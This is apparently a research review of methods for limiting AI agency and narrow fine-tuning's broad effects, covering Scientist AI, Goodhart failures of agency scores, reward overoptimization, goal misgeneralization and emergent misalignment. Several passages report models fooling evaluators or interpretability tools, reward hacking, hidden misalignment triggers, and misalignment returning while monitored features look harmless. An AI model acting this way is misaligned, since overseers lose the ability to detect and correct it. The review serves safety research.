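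*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the design further by proposing training data that distinguishes facts from statements that people made. For example, the sentence "AI will never surpass humans" would become a record that a certain author wrote it, and the system would separately estimate whether it is true. According to LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, this should keep the system from imitating the goal-directed or deceptive patterns in human writing. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, founded the nonprofit LawZero in 2025 to build Scientist AI.

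The 2026 paper also proves a limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

Bengio and colleagues group randomly initialized predictors by their training loss and define R as the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R is one in a trillion and C is 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a billion.

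The proof doesn't establish that R and C are small for a real network. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm on many questions in a coordinated way. If a harmful plan requires 20 such mistakes, each independent and with a probability of one in ten, the probability of all 20 is 10^−20. But if one predictor in a thousand has a single internal flaw that causes all 20, such as a hidden optimizer, the probability is at least one in a thousand.

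They reply that even a hidden optimizer must produce a coordinated pattern of errors, and that training never rewards this pattern for its consequences. Training could then favour the pattern only by accident, which would keep C small. This is a good reason to expect less agency than in a system trained to achieve results in the world. The argument is weaker if search makes predictions more accurate, because training would then favour search without rewarding its consequences. The search would still need a harmful goal to be dangerous, and nobody knows how likely that is.

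### Is there a line between predictor and agent?

Some critics think the proposal separates agents from non-agents too sharply. Anyone could ask Scientist AI what a skilled agent would do next, carry out the answer, report the result and ask again. The whole system would then be an agent, even if the predictor had no goals. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and say that agency comes in degrees. They propose that a second instance check whether an answer is likely to cause harm and withhold it if the risk is too high. In the 2026 design, separate software that people can inspect does any planning. But the check protects only users who keep it in place, and the proof doesn't cover agents built on top of the predictor.

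A defender might reply that agency is more likely when training gives constant feedback and rewards outcomes in the world, especially distant ones. By that standard, Scientist AI would be much less agentic than a system trained to raise a company's share price. Critics argue that the comparison should be between systems of equal ability. If training a non-agent to the same level takes far more computation, the larger model could develop more agency in other ways. Jones's results show that replacing search with extra training can take a lot of computation, but not whether that training would make the model more agentic.

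Another objection is that predictions about a world where nobody sees the answer may be wrong in the real world, where people see it and act on it. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues more broadly that a successful Scientist AI would have the same alignment failures as agents. It also predicts that the method will fall short for practical and theoretical reasons.

It is also hard to make sure the system says what it believes. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes truthfulness (saying what is true) from honesty (saying what one believes). Developers can reward true answers only where they can check them, and a model trained this way may still be dishonest in other situations. Bengio and colleagues respond by having the system express its reasoning as statements in ordinary language, each with a probability, so people can question the steps. They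 accept that beliefs the network can't put into words could remain hidden, and rely on the C × R argument to cover that case.

### Progress since 2025

The theory has developed faster than the system. The 2026 paper specifies what the process for separating facts from statements must achieve but doesn't provide a finished procedure. Summarizing an interview with Bengio, Wiblin writes that Scientist AI would not require rebuilding AI from scratch and would differ from current models mainly in its training objective and data format. It could therefore use a standard transformer, whose architecture would do little to prevent agent-like computation inside the network.

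LawZero has also published experiments on existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, not on Scientist AI. The models could detect when researchers had disturbed their activations, and could often identify the affected sentence. LawZero discusses whether a model could use such signals to tell that it is in training, a question that matters for safety.

According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check*, published in November 2026, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. They will start as guardrails that estimate the risk of harm from another AI system's proposed action and block the action if that risk is too high. Using the predictor this way would test it on unfamiliar actions by capable agents. Researchers would need to compare the predictor's network with that of an equally accurate model trained in the ordinary way to learn whether the design also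 avoids agent-like structure.

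## When a measurement of agency becomes the target

Penalties, filters and architecture searches all act on a score for agency, such as one from a probe or a behavioural measure of goal-directedness, rather than on agency itself. Even if the score tracks agency well in the models developers have studied, it may stop doing so once they select models for low scores.

Goodhart's law applies when a measurement of agency becomes the target of selection. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that statistical regularities "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon" them, as *Embedded Agency* (2019) recounts. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

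### Ways a score can fail

*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's division of Goodhart's law into four kinds.

*Regressional* failure occurs when selecting on a measurement also selects for its noise. A basketball team that picks players by height alone will get some tall people who play badly. In the same way, the models with the lowest agency scores will include some whose agency the detector underestimated by chance.

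*Extremal* failure happens when a relationship that holds for ordinary cases fails at extreme values. Longer answers from a chatbot may be better up to a point, after which extra length adds nothing. Similarly, a low detector score may indicate little planning among ordinary networks, while the very lowest scores may belong to networks that plan in a format the detector was never exposed to.

*Causal* failure happens when the score and the thing developers care about are correlated but neither causes the other. If a probe for planning mostly detects hard problems, training can lower the probe's output without reducing planning.

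In *adversarial* failure, something games the measure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) warn that developers who use interpretability tools to penalize deception may get a model that deceives the tools as well.

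### How much of a low score is error

Suppose a model's score is its true agency plus an independent error. Both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Among models with score s, the average agency is then

s × Var(agency) / (Var(agency) + Var(error)) = s/2.

On average, half of a low score reflects the model's true agency and the rest is measurement error. If developers train 1,000 models and keep the one with the lowest score, that score will average about −4.6, and the model's true agency about −2.3. With a perfect detector, the chosen model's true agency would average about −3.2. If the error had four times the variance of agency, only a fifth of a low score would reflect true agency.

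This noise makes selection less efficient, but a lower score still means less agency on average. That can change if the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that very large errors are much more common than under a normal distribution. In the last column below, the error has the same variance as the normal error but follows a scaled Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails.

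| Score | Average agency, normal error | Average agency, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| −6 | −3.0 | −0.8 |
| −10 | −5.0 | −0.4 |

If the measurement error has heavy tails, a score of −10 is much more likely to come from one huge error than from a very unusual model. About one model in 4,500 scores that low or lower, compared with fewer than one in a trillion when the error is normally distributed. Developers who search through enough models will find some of these low scorers, which will be almost as agent-like as the average model.

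Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general version of this for selection on high scores. If the error is independent of the quantity people want and has a sufficiently heavier tail, selecting ever higher scores eventually gains nothing. If the error's tail falls off fast enough and the wanted quantity has no upper limit, the gain grows without limit. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds a worse case, in which the score and the wanted quantity are negatively correlated among the top scores. This happens when the error follows a power law with a heavier tail than the wanted quantity's.

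Kwa and colleagues also examined two networks that score chatbot answers. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests that the networks' errors were too. But the proofs that selection keeps working assume independent errors, and Kwa and colleagues think real errors probably aren't independent.

Nobody has published a similar check of an agency detector. There is some reason to expect large errors, because a detector can miss a whole plan if the network stores it in an unfamiliar format. Limiting the score to a fixed range, as a probe that outputs a probability does, prevents the runaway case, but it doesn't help the developers distinguish a disguised agent from a non-agent when both score 0.01.

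### The rise and fall of true reward

The best measurements of Goodhart's law in machine learning are from 2022 and used models that are small by today's standards. Chatbot developers often train a *reward model*, a network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer, and then optimize the chatbot to score well with it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far this optimization can go before the answers get worse. Human judgements were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion weights to label pairs of answers instead. They then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion weights on those labels.

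They optimized against the proxies in two ways. In *best-of-n* sampling, the chatbot writes n answers and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, training changes the chatbot's weights to raise the proxy's score. The true (gold) reward R, compared with that of the starting model, followed

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the optimized chatbot's answers have moved from the original's. The divergence is the logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become, averaged over the optimized chatbot's answers. For best-of-n, the divergence equals log n − (n − 1)/n. The fitted numbers α and β describe the gain from optimization and the loss that eventually overtakes it.

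With best-of-n, the true reward peaks at d = α/(2β). If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the reward rises to 1 at d = 2, which corresponds to picking from about 150 answers. With about 22,000 answers it falls to 0.75, and at d = 4 the whole gain is gone, even though the proxy's score keeps rising.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimization. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Making the chatbot larger did not make the peak come earlier.

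Independent normal noise can't explain the fall, because the true reward would keep rising under it. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal failure, in which optimization moves the answers away from the kind the proxy was trained on. They did not expect adversarial failure, because their models were too weak for it, and they warned that the formulas might not hold for stronger models.

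### What later work changed

The curve also appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that train a chatbot directly on pairs of answers, with GPT-4 as the judge. The reinforcement learning formula fitted well there, but a quadratic in d, which Gao and colleagues used for best-of-n, fitted about as well. The curve's general shape is therefore better established than the logarithm in the reinforcement learning formula.

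The fall isn't inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount. It still ranks the answers correctly, so optimizing it does no harm. The harm depends on whether the proxy's errors favour the answers that optimization selects.

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove that under best-of-n and similar methods, true reward changes direction at most once as optimization increases, provided it is bounded. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

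The claim that answer quality reverses direction only once as the number of samples grows seems too strong. Suppose an answer is good only if its proxy score lies between the 90th and 99.9th percentiles or in the top 0.001%. If the highest-scoring answer is picked, the chance that it is good is about 10% with one sample, 95% with 50, 10% with 10,000 and almost 100% with a million. A single reversal must therefore depend on a reasonably simple relationship between proxy score and true quality, and a developer who sees a score start to mislead can't assume that it will keep misleading with more samples.

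The clearest advance concerns data. Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the number of comparisons affects the peak. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They prove that the gain over the starting model is at most

σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

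where K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimization can't raise this limit, so the safe amount of optimization depends on the data. More data raises the limit very slowly. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only 37%.

They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion weights and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The peak reward grew roughly in line with √(log M), as predicted, though log M fitted about equally well for the smallest proxy. As in 2022, the labels came from a model instead of people. The experiment only selected or reweighted existing answers, so it didn't test the rule on a chatbot trained against the proxy.

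### Where the comparison with agency fails

Gao and colleagues could locate the peak because they had a gold model. Nobody has a gold standard for agency, so developers who push an agency score down can't plot a similar curve to see when to stop.

The distance d is also the wrong measure of pressure on a network's internals because it measures changes in the model's outputs. Re-encoding can lower an agency score while leaving every output the same. In that case d is 0, and both formulas predict no change.

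A third difference is that the developers ultimately want a narrow model, and agency is itself a proxy for breadth. Suppose that breadth, like the score in the first example, is agency plus independent variation of equal variance. A model whose score is three standard deviations below average will be about 2.1 standard deviations below average in agency, but only 1.5 in breadth. This still assumes that the link between agency and breadth holds under selection, which Hjalmar Wijk doubted.

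### Proxies that models learn for themselves

Models can also learn a proxy when the developers' measure is correct. The CoinRun agents were rewarded only for reaching the coin, but they learned to head for the end of the level. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the original game, in which the coin was always at the end of the level, to test whether agents can handle levels they haven't seen. An agent that ignored the coin and headed for the end would have done very well on that test.

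*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports this and three related experiments. Shah and colleagues added others, including one with a large language model.

| Experiment | In training | In the test | What the model did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin at the right-hand end | Coin in a random place | Ran to the end |
| Maze, fixed cheese | Cheese in the top right corner | Cheese in a random place | Went to the corner |
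| Maze, two cues | Reward is a yellow line | A yellow gem and a red line | Usually chose the gem |
| Keys and Chests | Twice as many chests as keys, reward for opening chests | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |
| Partner in a 3D world | Partner visits targets in the right order | Partner visits them in a wrong order | Followed the partner |
| Arithmetic dialogue | Ten examples, each with two unknowns | No unknowns | Asked needless questions, such as "What's 6?" |

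In the two-cue maze, the agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 runs. The agent with the misleading partner did worse than one that moved at random, even though it could observe its own negative rewards.

It is hard to say exactly what such an agent has learned to pursue. In CoinRun, it could be the wall at the end or moving right. When the experimenters made the wall passable, the agent ran through it in all 114 runs in which it reached the wall. But the training method also used a second network, which estimates future reward, and this network had learned a different proxy from the same rewards. It gave the highest value to positions just before the wall, and whether the coin was visible made no clear difference to its estimates.

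The wrong targets can form a consistent pattern. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, then gave each one 276 choices between pairs of objects. Training had not constrained these choices, but in about 90% of held-out cases, a single value for each object correctly predicted which of the two an agent would reach more often. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and agents retrained on a second object kept some preference for features of the first.

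Something similar may affect language models. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* reports that in grid tests, GPT-OSS-20B always used a key correctly when a door blocked its way, but was also drawn to keys that opened nothing. The paper suggests that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

### The effect of varied training data

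A few training examples that separate the goal from its proxy can greatly reduce goal misgeneralization. In CoinRun, randomly placing the coin in just 2% of training levels was enough to do this. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) varied this percentage in three similar games built for the study. With ordinary training, agents kept pursuing the proxy until about 10% of levels distinguished it from the goal in two of the games, and about 1% in the third.

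They also proved that rare examples may not be enough. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1 and pursuing the proxy reduces the reward in only 1% of levels. An agent that always pursues the proxy then loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average reward could still produce this agent.

Their remedy trains the agent more often on levels where it has high *regret*, the gap between its reward and the best possible reward. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret whenever the cheese is away from the corner, so those levels come up more often. When the best possible reward was known, the strongest version avoided the failure at every nonzero percentage of unusual levels tested, down to 0.001%. When that reward had to be estimated in Keys and Chests, the same version did worse than ordinary training. The method also needs correct rewards in the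 unusual levels.

This changes what a model uses its abilities for without limiting them, so it is an alternative to Wijk's strategy of keeping models narrow. However, developers still need training situations in which the goal and the proxy call for different behavior.

### Competence without selection for agency

These experiments count against relying on an agency filter. Small networks competently worked toward the wrong target, although nobody had selected them for containing a recognizable planner. The game-playing networks in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* had no memory from one moment to the next, and the paper states that it does not demonstrate learned optimization. Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization without requiring an internal goal or search, so a filter based on either could pass a model that fails this way.

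The evidence has two gaps. These researchers didn't search the networks for planning, and the Sokoban networks, which also learned from rewards alone, contained some. The agents were also only narrowly competent, so the experiments show that malign failure doesn't require broad abilities, but not that broad abilities can exist without agent-like structure.

A behavioural score would do no better at separating the good agents from the bad. "Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning", the CoinRun paper, applied the calculation of Orseau and colleagues to scripted paths through a grid. The calculation gave a 0.9999 probability that a path came from an agent, whether the path led to the right target or the wrong one. An inept path scored 0.07, so a penalty on this score would have favoured it over the path to the right target.

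### The case for weak selection

A defender of penalties could accept all this and still argue for using an agency score gently. In Gao and colleagues' curves, true reward rises before it falls. Even with heavy-tailed error, a model that scores −3 is still less agent-like than average.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a theoretical version of this argument. It proves that a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe by maximizing an imperfect reward, unless an astronomical amount of information went into specifying that reward. But it also proves that however little information is available, some imperfect reward makes things better than they are now if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. The paper calls this "Goldilocks' Law". The proof doesn't show how to find such a reward or how limited the capabilities must be.

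Stopping early is the simplest way to keep selection weak. Gao and colleagues found that adding a penalty on KL divergence had the same effect on true reward as stopping sooner. Khalaf and colleagues developed a method for finding the best stopping point, but it needs some examples with known true rewards. For an agency penalty, developers could measure breadth directly by testing the model on unfamiliar tasks kept out of training, and stop when its performance on them no longer fell. They would learn little about how the model behaves in situations unlike those tasks.

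Updating the measure also helps in theory. Gao and colleagues calculated that retraining the proxy on fresh labels, so that the optimization happens in k equal stages, raises the true reward by βd log k. They didn't test this, and the calculation assumes that α and β stay constant. Fel and colleagues had similar success with their bird classifier when they re-estimated the penalized direction often enough.

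Developers can also combine several measures. In the example with normal errors, averaging four detectors with independent errors raises the share of a low score that is real from a half to four fifths. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because all the detectors miss the same disguises, the share rises only to about 62%, and adding more detectors can't raise it above two thirds. Aouad and colleagues cite two studies in which groups of reward models reduced overoptimization, though one of the studies concluded that such groups don't eliminate it.

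Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested a mixture of goals in *CoinRun*. Their method, which is proprietary to the company Aligned AI, used unlabelled images from levels where the coin had been moved to produce two candidate rewards, one for reaching the end of the level and one for getting the coin.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Simple rule that always moves right | 55.50% |
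| Standard trained agent | 59.13% |
| Agent trained on the average of both candidates | 65.42% |
| Agent trained on the candidate a person chose | 71.70% |

Averaging over the two candidates improved on the standard agent by half as much as knowing the right answer did. It worked because one of the candidates was correct. A mixture of agency detectors that all miss the same kind of agent would lack that advantage.

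Weak selection may still not make a model narrow. In the earlier example, 90% of passing models were broad, and 95% of the broad models and 10% of the narrow ones were agents. A cautious filter that rejected half of all agents and no other models would lower the share of broad models only to 83%. If 99.9% of passing models were broad, as might happen under very demanding tests, the same filter would lower the share only to 99.8%.

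## Cases where changing internals narrowed generalization

Wijk feared that a model pushed away from one kind of internals would generalize just as broadly with stranger ones. The best evidence against this comes from *emergent misalignment*, in which training a language model on a narrow task makes it behave badly on unrelated ones. Researchers have greatly reduced this spread by changing the model's internals during training. This tests Wijk's argument only indirectly, because it involves overly broad character rather than overly broad ability.

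### A narrow task with broad effects

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with security flaws. (Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a small, specialized dataset.) The model then also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, and called for the eradication of humanity.

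The training set had 6,000 examples. Nadaf (2026) reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance. Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code, and on insecure code that the prompts presented as teaching material. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that neither produced the effect. The flawed code alone therefore can't explain the effect, and it seems to matter what the examples implied about the writer's intentions.

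Later results are less clear. Nadaf repeated the comparison on a model with 14 billion weights and got misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after training on insecure code, but 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version. In *Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence in this field, models trained on harmless but odd data gave misaligned answers at similar rates, 5.9% for unusual aesthetic preferences and 4.5% for scatological ones. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost immediately, but that the apparent correction was largely due to a difference in length between the good and bad replies.

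The percentages also depend on how researchers measure them. Usually another language model scores each answer for alignment and coherence, and an answer counts as misaligned if it is coherent but scores below 30 out of 100 for alignment. Domingues and colleagues point out that changing the questions, the judge or the thresholds can change the rate considerably. They scored eight kinds of bad behaviour separately and found that models with nearly the same overall rate could misbehave in very different ways. The rates below therefore can't be compared across experiments, but comparing each one with its own experiment's baseline is still informative.

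### Why the change spreads

One explanation is that the model already has internal features for various characters, and that training on bad examples strengthens the features for bad characters. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tested this in four open models by *steering*, which means adding a chosen direction to a model's activations as it runs. Steering a single feature made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and could return misaligned models almost to normal. When they searched a million web documents for the sources of these features, they found stories about villains and domination.

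Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the model doesn't switch to an evil character everywhere. They measured how far each test prompt was from the average training prompt in the original model's activations. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, prompts further from the training data drew less harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 (−1 would mean exactly opposite rankings). Models only instructed to act evil showed no such pattern on average. Rewriting the training content from advice into code, or the reverse, cut the misalignment rate by about half.

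These accounts may be compatible, since a character feature could become stronger mainly on prompts that resemble the training data. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used activations from before fine-tuning to predict how harmful the answers to particular questions would be afterwards, and explained 20% to 50% of the variation.

The disagreement matters because, if all misaligned models used the same direction, developers could find it once and block it in every model. Li and colleagues found that models trained on different kinds of bad advice had similar directions, but these were nearly unrelated to the directions in models trained on code. Removing a medical-advice model's own direction lowered its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing an insecure-code model's direction from the same model raised the rate to 15.3%.

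### Removing a concept while the model learns

Casademunt and colleagues introduced *concept ablation fine-tuning* in 2025. Developers find the directions in a model's activations that represent an unwanted concept, then set the activations' components along those directions to zero during fine-tuning. This filter also applies when training calculates weight updates. It closely resembles the filter in Fel and colleagues' linear model, where the blocked information returned.

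Nadaf's main experiment used the same idea. Nadaf found the directions by running answers that a model had already written through the model twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once with one describing the speaker as careful. The answers were identical in both runs, so the activations differed only because of how the instruction described the speaker. The directions for four unrelated topics overlapped far more than chance would predict, even before the model had any harmful fine-tuning.

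Filtering out these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while filtering out the same number of random directions changed nothing. Adding the directions to the original model made it give misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. But the filter also removed the narrow behaviour the training was supposed to teach, so the model had not learned to generalize more narrowly.

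Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Inoculation Adapters* why such results can mislead. A learning rate of zero would also prevent emergent misalignment, because the model would learn nothing. Their own tests use data that teach a wanted and an unwanted trait together. In one, they trained a model on reckless advice about extreme sports, translated into French. The model was supposed to learn to answer in French without becoming misaligned.

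In nine such tests of several methods, concept ablation did worse on average than the best methods at suppressing the unwanted trait while keeping the wanted one. The ranking varied a lot between tests, and the margins of error were wide. In the French test, the model went through the training data only once, so the result doesn't show whether any of the methods would still work with longer training.

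### Supplying the trait instead

*Preventative steering*, which Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed in 2025, takes the opposite approach and adds the unwanted trait during training. It uses a *persona vector*, which is the average difference in activations between replies that show a trait and replies that don't. Developers add this vector to the activations throughout fine-tuning and remove it afterwards. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the model then doesn't need to move in that direction to fit the data.

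Suppose that fitting the data requires the activations to move 3 units toward "malicious". If the developers add those 3 units themselves with a steering vector, the errors that would have trained the model to become malicious disappear. When they remove the vector, the model is no more malicious than before. A filter leaves those errors in place, so training continues to push the model to reduce them in some other way. In principle, steering should therefore create less pressure for the trait to return in another form.

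In Riché and colleagues' tests, preventative steering was among the best of the existing methods at balancing the two traits. It also worked in two of three tests in which the unwanted trait was hard to produce with instructions. But a single vector can supply only traits that correspond to a direction in the activations. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that the standard method fails to find a direction for some traits, though researchers could sometimes use one from a related model.

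Riché and colleagues' own method replaces the vector with an *inoculation adapter*, a small set of extra weights that they first train to produce only the unwanted trait. They attach it to the model, keep it fixed while a second adapter learns the task, and then remove it. One of their tests is especially relevant to Wijk's argument because it concerns an ability. The model was trained on French answers written in a cipher, and the goal was for it to learn French but not the cipher. With ordinary fine-tuning, it began to learn both, but with all three versions of the method, it learned to answer in French without reliably acquiring the cipher, although it had never seen an unencoded French word in training.

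This is good evidence that training can separate two abilities that always occur together in the data. To separate them, the researchers needed examples that taught the cipher without the task, and they had to know in advance that the cipher was the unwanted part.

A broad change can also seem gone when it is only hidden. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested three common remedies that don't edit internals: mixing in harmless data, fine-tuning on good examples afterwards, and *inoculation prompting*, which tells the model to misbehave during training. All three could produce models that passed the standard tests but became broadly misaligned when a prompt contained certain cues. Riché and colleagues found fewer and much weaker hidden triggers with the simplest version of their adapter than with inoculation prompting, but more with the version that best preserved the wanted trait.

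### Blocking the features that cause the spread

*BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) is the most direct test of a structural penalty. In their main experiments, Ustaomeroglu and Qu fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model, on 5,900 examples of incorrect financial advice. They wanted the model to learn to give this bad advice without becoming harmful on other topics, which is a demanding test because the two behaviors are so similar.

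They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a layer's activations into a large number of features, here about 131,000. They then chose which features to block in three stages:

1. They compared the original model with a misaligned one and kept the 250 features that had risen most and the 250 that had fallen most.
2. They steered each feature to see whether it could make the original model misbehave and the misaligned model behave better.
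3. They adjusted the strength of the steering for the most promising features, allowing at most 10% incoherent answers, and kept the 20 that had the greatest effect.

They fine-tuned the original model again with a penalty on these 20 features. For a feature that rises with misalignment, the penalty is

max(0, z − z₀)²,

where z is the feature's activation in the model during training and z₀ is its activation in the original model on the same text. If z₀ is 0.2 and z rises to 0.5, the penalty is 0.09. If z falls to 0.1, there is no penalty. For features that fall with misalignment, the signs are reversed.

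Without the penalty, 40% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. A moderate penalty reduced this to 21% with almost no side effects. A penalty 100 times as strong reduced it to 2.8%, but 12% of answers became incoherent. When the researchers also froze all layers after the penalized one, misalignment fell from 38% to 3% and incoherence stayed close to normal. The model still learned to give bad financial advice.

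Penalizing the same 20 features also reduced misalignment from other narrow tasks, such as giving bad legal advice or writing vulnerable code. Averaged over six tasks, the penalty cut misalignment by 93%, so the model did not immediately develop an equally broad substitute for those features. The penalty also increased incoherent answers by 2.7 percentage points and reduced performance on the narrow task by about 4% in relative terms. Penalizing 20 random features had no effect, and penalizing the 20 that had changed most, without using steering tests to choose them, helped only partly.

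These results count against a strong version of Wijk's objection, in which the model would generalize just as broadly whatever internals the developers penalized. The transfer between tasks is also more encouraging than the result of Li and colleagues' experiment with the wrong direction. The difference may be due to method, since these results came from blocking 20 causally tested features during training, while Li and colleagues removed a single direction from a finished model.

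### Longer training brought it back

Ustaomeroglu and Qu then trained for more than one pass through the data, and misalignment gradually returned even under strong penalties. After two passes with one fairly strong penalty, about 32% of the answers were misaligned. The penalty term stayed near zero throughout, so anyone who monitored only those 20 features would have thought the method was still working.

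They tried to find out why the misalignment returned despite the penalty. It came back even when the later layers were frozen, so it didn't depend on those layers learning to restore it. Copying the original model's activations at the penalized layer into the retrained model, for every token it wrote, eliminated the misalignment. So the cause was present at or before that layer, in a form that the 20 features didn't capture. A new search of the same layer found other features that could steer the model's behaviour, with about 60% of the original set's average effect. Adding these and others to the penalty, for a total of 100 features, kept misalignment lower.

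Wijk expected selection against a structure to fail this way, with the model generalizing broadly again while the detector classified its internals as harmless. The result also fits Fel and colleagues' account of re-encoding, including the benefit of updating the penalty. But the evasion took extra training, and developers usually stop fine-tuning when the model has learned its task. A temporary penalty can still be useful to them if they know how long it works.

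### The narrow solution is harder to keep

In "Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy", Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues set out to train a model that gave bad advice on one topic and behaved normally elsewhere. To get one, they had to add a penalty on KL divergence from the original model. Something must have favoured the broad solution, even though nobody rewarded the model for misbehaving on other topics.

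Zhang and colleagues compared the general and narrow solutions by efficiency (how much a weight change of a given size lowers the training loss) and stability (how well the solution survives small disturbances). They found that the general solution was much easier to reach by these measures. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) reports that the misalignment became general again when training continued briefly without the penalty.

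A preference for simple solutions could explain this. "Give harmful advice" is a shorter rule than "give harmful advice about medicine and good advice about everything else". No general test here requires the broad solution, but the model learns it anyway because it requires a smaller change to what the model has already learned.

Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrow solution without a penalty by fine-tuning a model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. None produced a model that behaved clearly better on other questions while fitting the training data equally well. In most cases, the better a model fitted the narrow data, the more misaligned it became elsewhere. The search was limited, but it suggests that ordinary training is unlikely to find the narrow solution by chance.

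A KL penalty depends only on the model's answers, so unlike a penalty on features, it can't be lowered by re-encoding alone. But it covers only the prompts developers include, and in Ustaomeroglu and Qu's comparison, it hurt performance on the narrow task more than the feature penalty did for the same reduction in misalignment.

### Making a narrow network from a broad one

The experiments on misalignment all left the model's general abilities in place. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) studied how to produce networks with only the abilities needed for one job. They showed that training on that job alone can fail when a skill depends on simpler ones.

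In a test by Michaud and colleagues, a network receives a row of 64 switches and must learn to report whether an odd number of a particular 16 are on, without being given which 16 matter. Some networks were also trained on four easier tasks, each using four of the 16 switches. Of 40 networks trained on this mixture, 27 learned the hard task within two billion examples, compared with none of the 40 trained only on the hard task. The easier tasks probably taught the networks partial answers that they could combine. Michaud and colleagues call the task contrived and point out that many real systems, such as self-driving cars, don't need such broad training. But if a skill does need it, developers must train a broad network first and narrow it afterwards.

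Researchers tried to narrow generalization by *pruning*, which removes the parts of a network that matter least for a chosen task. In a network that had learned two separate hard tasks, they removed as many neurons as they could while keeping the first task recoverable. The second task often partly survived because the two tasks shared neurons. The amount of overlap depended heavily on the random numbers used in training.

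A penalty solved this problem. They continued training on the first task alone and added

R = Σ √(sum of the squared weights of a neuron), summed over all neurons.

The penalty R favours putting the weights into few neurons. If the squared weights add up to 25, R is 5 when they all belong to one neuron and about 7.1 when two neurons share them equally. After training with this penalty, the researchers could prune the network further, and they could no longer recover the second task at any level of pruning. The penalty on internals clearly narrowed the network's abilities. It worked without a detector for the unwanted skill, because keeping anything the first task didn't need would not have improved performance on the training data.

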